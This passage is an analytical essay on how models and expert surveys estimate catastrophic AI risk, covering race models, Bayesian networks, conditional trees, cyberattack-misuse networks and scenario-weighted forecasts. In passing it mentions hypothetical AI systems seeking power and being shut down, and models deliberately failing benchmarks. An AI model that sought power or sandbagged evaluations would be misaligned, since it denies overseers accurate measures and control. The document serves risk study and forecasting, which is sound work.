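Carlsmith's chain models whether every step happens, but not whether something else happens first. In 2023 Froolow, a pseudonymous modeller who has taught model-building in health economics, tested how much this omission matters. Froolow had searched online AI risk forums and found many methods for estimating the numbers in a model, but only one fully published model structure, Carlsmith's.

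Froolow kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each link a duration as well as a probability. A simulation runs thousands of times and records which of three outcomes comes first: a catastrophe caused by AI that people can't control, a catastrophe from another source such as nuclear war or a pandemic, or a solution to alignment that removes the risk of losing control.

The inputs came mainly from Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Their answers implied a 17.8% chance of catastrophe once people invent advanced AI, including 9.7 percentage points for AI out of human control. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Froolow asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. These medians place the solution a few years after the catastrophe, but about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and a model that uses only medians leaves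 out their answers.

To isolate the effect of structure, Froolow fixed the probability of each step at the survey average and let only the dates vary. Switching from Carlsmith's structure to the race cut the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

Part of this fall doesn't mean humanity is safer. In some runs, AI causes no catastrophe only because something else already has, and Froolow acknowledges that quite a lot of the probability moved to other bad outcomes.

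The size of the fall in risk may also depend on an unstated assumption that the two dates are independent. Froolow describes picking each date at random from the survey answers. Suppose that one respondent expects a catastrophe in 2040 and a solution in 2045, while another expects them in 2080 and 2085. If the simulation draws the two dates separately, a quarter of the runs will combine a catastrophe in 2080 with a solution in 2045. The risk will fall by a quarter, although neither respondent expects the solution to come first. Drawing both dates from the same respondent avoids this.

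Unlike most of Carlsmith's links, the link from alignment to catastrophe in this model is clearly causal. Solving alignment earlier would reduce the risk. Froolow also used the model to estimate that inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 would roughly halve the risk, because researchers would have longer to work on alignment. This estimate assumes that delaying AI would not change when alignment is solved. If researchers need to study advanced systems before they can solve alignment, a delay would postpone the solution too and reduce the risk by less. Froolow was not confident that the model was good enough for such estimates.

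Froolow lists other limits. The model treats alignment as something researchers solve perfectly and all at once, and it assumes that they lack time, when the real constraint might be money or expertise. It also leaves out how governments might change alignment research funding as the danger grows. The survey had flaws, such as ambiguous questions, and the model counts respondents who gave no date for alignment as believing it impossible. The 6.7% is therefore not a better forecast than 9.8% in every respect, but the experiment shows that an assumption few people had examined can matter as much as a substantial disagreement about the numbers.

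### When visible danger weakens the incentive

Another modeller built a Bayesian network from many of the same factors but connected them differently. Carlsmith's chain puts incentives before the difficulty of alignment, so it can't represent people losing interest in building a system because they can see it is dangerous. The network has arrows from the system's dangerous features to the incentive to build it. In the network, the chance of a strong incentive is 80% if those features are hidden, and 1% if people can see that the system has misaligned goals and can escape control.

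This arrangement allows the network to estimate the effect of a policy that makes AI systems easier to inspect. With the network's central values, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is about 2.9% if dangerous features stay hidden and 0.2% if people can see them. Such a policy would therefore be very valuable if the arrows are right. But the modeller calls the numbers for incentives speculative. Developers in a race might also continue after seeing the danger, and the network allows for this only roughly, with a 50% chance that somebody builds the system even without a strong incentive.

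### A map of arguments

The team behind the Analytica version had started with a much larger project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks, in 2021. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk, including hardware progress, how quickly AI might improve itself, which safety research could help, and how people might lose control. The team chose most of the links based on a literature review and its own understanding, then asked outside researchers for feedback.

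An arrow on this map means that information about the first hypothesis should change the probability of the second. The team warns that the map is not a causal model, although some arrows represent causes. For example, more progress in hardware would presumably bring advanced AI sooner.

Other arrows mean only that one claim is evidence for another. The map uses analogies, including one with human evolution, to help estimate how fast AI will improve. If human intelligence grew rapidly after a few small changes in the brain, that may be a reason to expect AI to improve suddenly too. Human evolution doesn't influence AI progress in the relevant sense, but if the analogy is sound, both depend on how intelligence works, so the arrow stands in for a common cause. One could "intervene" on such a hypothesis only by changing people's minds about evolution, which would leave AI unchanged.

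Mixing the two kinds of arrow is harmless when the map is used to organise a debate. If a researcher learns that the evolutionary analogy fails, the arrows show which estimates rest on it and should be revised. The team also hoped to compare safety strategies using a version with numbers, but someone would first have to mark which arrows are causal.

The map has no feedback loops, but a reader could also mistake some of its double-headed arrows for them. Analytica draws a double-headed arrow between two parts of a model when arrows run in both directions between them, or when one part merely displays a copy of a variable from the other.

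### Questions ranked by information

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who each named events that would substantially change their estimate, such as AI shutting large numbers of people out of voting or banking. The team turned these into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters gave quick conditional forecasts on them. The superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then answered a smaller set more carefully.

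A *conditional tree* connects such events to the final outcome. Each link shows how much more or less likely the next event becomes if the previous one happens. McCaslin and colleagues call the trees simplified Bayesian networks, but note that they did not restrict the links to causal ones or ask the experts which links they considered causal.

They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how far the answer to a question should be expected to move a person's forecast. For a question Q and the outcome U, it is:

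P(Q) × D(P(U | Q), P(U)) + P(not Q) × D(P(U | not Q), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Dividing Q's value by the value of a question that would settle the matter completely gives the share of the uncertainty that Q resolves. A surprising event can score low because it probably won't happen, as can a likely event that wouldn't change anyone's mind.

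The table shows the average share for some of the questions and how many times as likely respondents thought extinction would be if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters: uncertainty resolved | Superforecasters: change in risk | Experts: uncertainty resolved | Experts: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | 23× | Not asked | Not asked |
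| AI denies many people access to money, voting, travel or other basics by 2030 | 3.6% | 13× | 1.3% | 1.9× |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 1.6% | 2.4× | 3.0% | 1.4× |
| There is no aligned AI with general abilities by 2070 | 0.4% | 0.8× | 14.7% | 1.5× |

The last row shows why such a ranking can't guide policy by itself. The superforecasters thought extinction would be less likely if nobody had built an aligned general AI by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took this as a sign that nobody had built any general AI. It doesn't follow that blocking alignment research would make people safer. The concerned experts thought extinction would be more likely under the same condition, perhaps because they expected general AI to exist by then whether or not it was aligned.

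The running example has the same problem. By this measure, learning whether progress is rapid would resolve about 7.5% of the uncertainty about catastrophe. The figure is the same whether rapid progress causes catastrophe or a race causes both, but preventing rapid progress would reduce the risk only in the first case.

These rankings are fragile even as measures of information. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the question resolves 25% of the uncertainty, and this one score accounts for most of the group's average of 3.6%. No difference between the questions' average scores was statistically significant.

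In a follow-up, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. They put the risk of extinction at 10.7 times their overall estimate if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did. Unlike separate questions, the combinations capture how the events depend on one another, but they don't show which event a government should try to prevent. McCaslin and colleagues leave that to a later stage of forecasting, in which experts and forecasters would directly estimate how much each policy reduces risk.

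### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

The models described so far estimate the risk of a catastrophe that could happen in several ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine specific kinds of cyberattack, each with its own Bayesian network. The steps of a cyberattack are better understood than the steps to an AI takeover, so the team could take most of the networks' structure from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' tactics. Cybersecurity experts then reviewed the models.

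Each network starts with an AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. One of the two benchmarks uses hacking puzzles, and the other uses real software flaws. The score is the hardest task the AI can complete. Arrows lead from the score to the four factors in the team's general method, which include the number of attackers and the damage per successful attack.

These arrows are correlational, because an AI model's hacking ability produces both its benchmark score and the help it gives to attackers. Training a model on the benchmark's own tasks could raise the score with little change in the danger. Making a model fail the benchmark on purpose would not reduce the danger from attackers who could restore its abilities. The arrows are useful for prediction as long as developers don't target the score itself. Murray and colleagues describe benchmarks as imperfect proxies for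 capability, and they had to rely on expert judgement for the numbers because no data directly link scores to real attacks.

The tactics form a chain, because an attack succeeds only if every tactic succeeds. As with Carlsmith's steps, the links don't have to follow the order in which attackers act. Any order gives the right overall probability if each link's probability is conditional on everything before it. But to reduce the experts' work, the team asked them to condition only on the *previous* tactic, reasoning that an attack with any failed tactic fails anyway.

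This shortcut is exact if success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier ones. Otherwise it can lose information. Suppose half of all targets have weak defences, where each tactic works 90% of the time, and half have strong defences, where each works 10% of the time. An attack that needs 14 tactics succeeds 11.4% of the time overall. Conditioning each tactic on only the one before gives 3.8%, because it ignores the evidence from earlier successes that the target's defences are weak. The error should be smaller in the real networks, since each covers a particular kind of attacker and target, and experts may assume that the attack has gone well so far.

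Murray and colleagues built their networks to estimate the overall chance of a successful attack, and they say the networks can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one tactic is to succeed given that another has. Some tactics have a fixed success rate of 100% in certain networks. One is gathering information about targets, because attackers can nearly always find something. A modeller therefore has to represent better information as a higher success rate in later tactics. A policy that made this information harder to gather would weaken a real attack, but a modeller couldn't represent the policy by lowering the success rate of information gathering.

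The networks also leave out most of what defenders do in response to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others can add defences later. Until then, the networks are better suited to short forecasts than long ones.

### Checking the links

In their 2026 workshop report, Jackson and colleagues count explicit causal structure among the main advantages of Bayesian networks. A network can represent an attack whose later stages depend on earlier ones, whereas simpler models often treat the stages as independent. They also describe a method that traces paths forwards from an AI system's features and backwards from possible harms. This could reveal routes to harm that a single chain omits, and such omissions were part of Soares's complaint.

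How to validate such a structure is one of the open questions that the report aims to clarify but not answer. The report notes that people researching catastrophic risks disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers, but usually express these disagreements through different stories instead of probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues make the most concrete proposals in the earlier paper on cyber threats. They argue that it isn't enough for a network to fit the data or for experts to agree with it in general terms, and they adapt tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. Modellers would check whether the arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold, whether important variables are missing, whether specialists find the model sensible, whether its results agree with other measures of risk, and whether it predicts new incidents. They would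 regularly review the structure as well as the numbers.

These tests would catch many mistakes, but a network with its arrows in the wrong places could pass all of them. In the running example, one diagram has an arrow from progress to catastrophe, and the other has a race that causes both. The two diagrams fit the same probabilities, and specialists could find either one sensible.

A better test of an arrow is to predict the result of a deliberate change. Suppose a developer is about to cut off a criminal group's access to an AI model. Modellers could first publish how many attacks they expect from the group with and without access, then count the attacks after the cutoff. If the group carries on as before with another company's model, the arrow from AI capability to attacks may still be right, because the cutoff did not reduce the group's AI capability as the modellers expected.

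## How do these choices change a scenario-weighted forecast?

When a government adopts a policy or a serious accident happens, a forecaster has to decide, based on the causal links, whether to change the scenario weights, the risks within the scenarios, or both.

### The fivefold gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the source of the running example's 10% and 2%, also covered earlier dates. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

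| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's summary of the survey describes all of these as forecasts *if* progress turns out to be slow or rapid. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not how it got there, so one expert may picture slow progress caused by a treaty and another may picture a stock market crash. Forecasting the risk in a slow-progress scenario is therefore different from forecasting what the risk would be if somebody imposed the slower pace on a world heading for the faster one.

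The institute nevertheless says the scenarios allow it to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". In econometrics, partially identifying an effect means narrowing it to a range. The institute may not have meant the phrase in this technical sense, but we can calculate the range for the running example. Suppose a policy prevents rapid progress in all 1,000 futures. The 800 futures that would have had slower progress anyway still contain their 16 catastrophes. The other 200 could contain anywhere from 0 to 200, because nobody has estimated what would happen in them at a slower pace. The risk under the policy is therefore between 1.6% and 21.6%, a range too wide to be much help.

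Two assumptions narrow this range. If rapid progress never prevents a catastrophe, slowing it would leave at most the current 20 catastrophes in the 200 futures. If these futures would be at least as dangerous at the slower pace as the other 800, at least 2% of them, or four, would still end in catastrophe. With both assumptions, the risk under the policy is between 2% and 3.6%.

The second assumption is reasonable if the common causes of progress and catastrophe mostly widen the gap. A race between companies would widen it, and so would governments leaving AI companies alone. But some common causes would narrow it. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, companies can deploy and improve them faster, so rapid progress would be a sign of lower risk. And if a frightening accident leads governments to slow AI down, some of the futures with slow progress will be ones where AI has already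 proved dangerous. If these causes outweigh the others, rapid progress would add more risk than the 8-point gap suggests.

Respondents' written explanations support a causal link. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policymakers and society have less time to adapt, which would be true even if nobody were racing. But this doesn't show how many of the 8 points the experts would attribute to that effect, and the institute's summary of the explanations includes nothing about competition between companies.

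Two other results from the survey help a little. One is the forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026, which experts expected to be $25 billion if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and progress in 2027 or later can't cause fraud in 2026. Faster progress in the second half of 2026 might explain some of the 24% difference. But the experts probably also took rapid progress by 2030 as evidence about how capable criminals' AI tools already are, or they may simply have assumed faster growth in losses every year. If they reasoned about catastrophes in the same way, part of the gap between their catastrophe forecasts isn't an effect of future progress either.

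The other result concerns catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk of one by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. With an AI risk of 2%, the total would be about 6.7%, again leaving about 5 points for other causes. Subtracting and dividing medians is crude, but the comparison helps check whether a common cause explains the gap in AI risk between the scenarios. Hostility between great powers, for example, might speed up AI and also make nuclear war more likely. In that case, the risk from other causes should be higher in the rapid scenario, but it seems to be about the same. The check is inconclusive if AI also prevents some other disasters. It also can't detect a common cause that affects only AI risk, such as a race in which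 companies skimp on testing.

### When the race and the pace both matter

The explanations and the cybercrime figures suggest that the gap is partly causal and partly not. In the running example, this means that the race (L) influences both progress and catastrophe, and rapid progress (R) also adds risk of its own. The following numbers fit that description:

| | Futures out of 1,000 | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
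|---|---|---|---|
| Race and rapid progress | 180 | 10.6% | 19.1 |
| Race only | 80 | 6.5% | 5.2 |
| Rapid progress only | 20 | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| Neither | 720 | 1.5% | 10.8 |

The 200 futures with rapid progress contain 20 catastrophes and the other 800 contain 16, so an observer still finds a risk of 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. To find the interventional probabilities, we keep the chance of a race at 26%, whatever happens to the pace of progress:

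P(C | do(R)) = 0.26 × 10.6% + 0.74 × 4.6% = 6.2%

P(C | do(not R)) = 0.26 × 6.5% + 0.74 × 1.5% = 2.8%

The effect of rapid progress is therefore about 3.4 percentage points, less than half of the observed gap.

A policy might also end the race. Only 2.7% of futures would then have rapid progress, and the risk would be 0.027 × 4.6% + 0.973 × 1.5% = 1.6%. The next table compares this mixed reading with two simpler ones, one in which only the pace of progress affects the risk directly and one in which only the race does. In all three, the race makes rapid progress more likely.

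| Policy | Only progress adds risk | Only the race adds risk | Both add risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Prevent rapid progress | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| End the race | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If only progress adds risk, preventing rapid progress is the slightly better policy. In the other two columns, ending the race is clearly better. A government that reads the whole gap as an effect of progress would therefore choose the wrong policy in both of those cases. (The 10.6%, 6.5%, 4.6% and 1.5% are just one way to split the gap, and many others would fit the survey's medians equally well.)

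A policy that prevents rapid progress reduces the weight of the rapid scenario to zero, but it also moves that scenario's futures into the remaining one. Before the policy, 80 of the remaining scenario's 800 futures had a race. Afterwards it contains all 1,000 futures, and 260 of them have a race. Its risk therefore rises from 2% to 2.8%, although no future that was already in it has become more dangerous. A forecaster who changed only the scenario weights would get 2%.

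### Policies that change weights, risks or both

Ending the race changes both the scenario weights and the risk within each scenario. The weight of the rapid scenario falls from 20% to 2.7%. The risk within it falls from 10% to 4.6%, and the risk in the other scenario falls from 2% to 1.5%. A forecaster who updated only the weights would predict an overall risk of 2.2%, and one who updated only the risks would predict 2.1%. Updating both gives the correct figure of 1.6%.

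Other policies mainly change the risk within a scenario. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on a survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. The study's paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the experts put only five risks above 10% in a scenario where people adopt pragmatic mitigations. These five include weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed above 5%. A forecaster could use estimates like these to lower the risk within each scenario without changing the scenario weights.

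A policy that makes AI safer may also change how fast it develops, so keeping the scenario weights fixed is a causal assumption too. Mandatory testing could slow progress, which would reduce the risk further, but companies and governments might also move faster once they believe the danger is under control. In the earlier example where only progress adds risk, better testing halves the risk under rapid progress, and the forecast falls from 3.6% to 2.6% if the weights stay the same. If better testing also raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, the forecast falls only to 3.5%, and at 53% it stays at about 3.6%.

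### What an early incident does to the weights

Events can change the weights too. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but a forecaster would still have had to consider whether it changed the weights.

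An incident affects a forecast both as evidence about the world and through people's responses to it. To separate these effects in the mixed reading, suppose an early incident has a 30% chance if there is a race and a 10% chance if there isn't, and has no other connection with progress or catastrophe. It then occurs in 152 of the 1,000 futures, 78 with a race and 74 without. Given the incident, the chance of a race is therefore 51% instead of 26%. If nobody responds, the chance of rapid progress rises from 20% to 37% and the risk of catastrophe from 3.6% to 5.6%.

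If governments respond by preventing rapid progress, the risk falls to 0.51 × 6.5% + 0.49 × 1.5% = 4.1%. This is still higher than the forecast before the incident, even though the rapid scenario now has no weight, because a race is now more likely. A forecaster who kept the survey's 2% for the slower scenario would underestimate the risk by half. If governments also ended the race, the risk would be 1.5%.

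The example stops after one response. In practice, that response affects the chance of further incidents, so a forecast over many years needs a feedback loop with separate variables for each time period.

### The study of AI's economic effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of scenarios to growth and jobs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a weight of 39% to slow progress by 2030, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Their median forecasts of annual economic growth up to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. The weighted average of these is 2.5%, the same as the economists' median forecast when they didn't assume any scenario.

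According to the study's abstract, about 10 million of the jobs lost by 2050 would be attributable to AI if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues calculated this by comparing the rapid-progress scenario with a slow one. The economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid, and to 59.2% if it is slow. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the two scenarios probably differ in ways other than AI capabilities, so the gap isn't "a cleanly identified causal effect". The Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), attributes the 10 million jobs to AI without this caveat.

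In its survey on catastrophes, the institute asked about attribution more directly, with one question about catastrophes caused by AI and another about catastrophes from any cause. The answers show how much of the risk within a scenario comes from AI, but not how much comes from the pace of progress. The 2% risk in the slow scenario also comes from AI, and slowing AI down wouldn't remove it.

Karger and colleagues came closest to an interventional question when they asked about six policies, such as paying for retraining or giving every adult $1,000 a month. They told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the political or other conditions under which the US might adopt it. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable, so without this instruction, a forecast of employment "if the US adopts a basic income" could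 include the job losses that led to the policy. FutureSearch's forecast about a pause included the shock that led to the pause in the same way. Under this instruction, economists expected retraining support to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points overall and by 1 point if progress is rapid.

The second of these estimates holds the scenario fixed. That is fine for retraining, which has little influence on the pace of AI progress, but it would leave out much of the intended effect of another policy on the list, a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would spend about $120 billion a year to speed progress up. For this policy, Karger and colleagues also asked respondents how likely each scenario would be if the US adopted it. Suppose the policy moved 10 points of weight from the slow scenario to the rapid one. If the differences in growth between scenarios are real effects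 of AI, average growth would rise by 0.13 percentage points a year. An estimate made within the rapid scenario would not include this increase. A modeller who wants the total effect of such a policy therefore needs both its effect on the weights and its effect within each scenario. Respondents to the question about weights also need the instruction to ignore why the US adopted the policy, because a government that starts a Manhattan Project probably already believes it is in a race.

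### Where forecasters disagree

Karger and colleagues also measured whether economists disagree more about how fast AI will progress or about what it will do to the economy. In the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, disagreement about what happens within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the total variation, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for only 0.3%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. In 2025, Tom Cunningham had reviewed forecasts of AI and growth and reached the opposite conclusion, that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

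The method doesn't guarantee this result. In the researchers' invented example with two forecasters, disagreement about the scenarios is the larger part of the total. But two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may still picture different capabilities, and the method would count that difference as disagreement about economic effects. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

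Differences between the scenarios account for only 5.1% of the total variation in growth up to 2030. For a rare event, this share can be small even when the scenario weights matter a lot. In the running example, the total variance is 0.036 × 0.964 = 0.0347, and the part between scenarios is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0010, or about 3%. Yet more than half of all catastrophes happen in the rapid scenario, and doubling its weight raises the forecast by nearly half. The share is small because most futures in either scenario have no catastrophe, so knowing the scenario doesn't settle whether there will be one.

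If experts on catastrophic risk resemble the economists, further research on when AI will reach a given level of capability would resolve little of their disagreement, and research on what happens at that level would resolve more. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey offers a hint of this. Forecasters who agreed that faster progress raises the risk still disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity.

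### Were the panel's weights probabilities?

The weights were disputed in 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, first reported the panel's 23% as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, although panelists had been asked for a share of the panel's future votes.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

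- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to get the most votes from the panel?
- What share of the votes will "rapid" get?

The answers can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of winning the panel's vote if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The expert's answer to the second question, the chance that "rapid" wins the vote, is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The third question asks what share of the votes "rapid" will get. Suppose the expert expects 86% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The organisers scored answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average, 35%. If they had scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert considers more likely.

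We can also run this calculation backwards. If experts expect votes of 86% and 20%, an answer of 23% to the third question implies that they give rapid progress only a 4.5% chance. With the running example's risks of 10% and 2%, a weight of 4.5% gives a 2.4% risk of catastrophe, while a weight of 23% gives 3.8%. Nobody knows which weight is closer to the experts' beliefs, because we don't know what votes they expected from the panel or which question they thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster has admitted misreading the third question.

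The researchers defended the question by saying that they can score predictions of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. They also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands and suggests first asking experts for their own probability, then adding a question about the vote that the organisers can score. The experts' own probability is the one that matters for a scenario-weighted forecast.

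Karger and colleagues' weights have a smaller problem of the same kind. They asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match, which is the second of the three questions. Their question about the Manhattan Project specified this as the probability that a scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The answers are at least probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that add up to 100%, but they equal the scenarios' probabilities only if the panel judges correctly.

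"Best match" also makes each scenario broader than its description. Progress only slightly nearer to "rapid" than to "moderate" counts towards the weight of the rapid scenario, as does progress far beyond "rapid". An expert who estimates the risk of catastrophe in a rapid scenario probably has the description itself in mind, so the weight and the risk may refer to different sets of futures.

### Combining figures from different panels

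The first obstacle to a scenario-weighted forecast is a missing figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives risks for slow and rapid progress but not for moderate progress, which has the largest weight. The economists' weights are 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. Multiplying each weight by its scenario's risk and adding the results gives 3.1% if the moderate risk is 2%, like the slow scenario's, and 6.9% if it is 10%, like the rapid scenario's.

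Even with the missing figure, the sum would combine answers from different groups surveyed at different times. The institute's panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in Karger and colleagues' sample. The two groups' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were close, at 3.0% and 3.3%. Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference in weights could come from who took part or when they were surveyed. They see it as early evidence that people may have come to expect faster progress. If so, the weight collected in 2025 for the rapid scenario is probably too low.

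The surveys also define catastrophe differently. The experts in the MIT survey judged most of the 24 risks at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The median expert in the institute's survey put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if progress is rapid. Who answered may explain part of this difference, but "catastrophic" in the MIT survey very likely includes events that kill far fewer people than a tenth of humanity, so a forecast should not include both sets of risks in the same sum.

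Combining medians causes problems even when they come from the same people. The median weights that Karger and colleagues' economists gave to the three scenarios add up to 98%, not 100%. More seriously, the median weight and the median risk may belong to different experts. Suppose three experts think a catastrophe is possible only if progress is rapid. Their probabilities of rapid progress are 10%, 20% and 60%, and their estimates of the risk in that case are, in some order, 1%, 10% and 40%. The product of the medians is 20% × 10% = 2% whichever expert gave which estimate, but the average of the experts' own forecasts depends on the pairing. If experts with higher probabilities of rapid progress also give higher risk estimates, their forecasts are 0.1%, 2% and 24%, which average 8.7%. If the first expert instead estimates the risk at 40%, the second at 1% and the third at 10%, their forecasts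 average 3.4%.

Karger and colleagues pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario by counting each person's forecast in proportion to the probability that person assigned to rapid progress. An expert who gives rapid progress a 40% chance therefore counts four times as much as one who gives it 10%. This is the right method for a scenario-weighted forecast because combining the scenario weights and risks then gives the same total as averaging each person's own forecast. The institute's 10% risk forecast is an ordinary median, in which both experts count equally. If people who expect rapid progress also tend to expect it to be dangerous, that forecast is too low to use with the panel's average scenario weights.

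As with a chain of steps, the remedy is to calculate each expert's own forecast before averaging. This requires a survey to ask every expert for three weights and three risks. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, the survey would need one more question. It could ask the same experts to estimate the risk if a treaty signed next year, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI had turned out to be, held progress at the slow scenario's pace. Their answer could replace the 2%.
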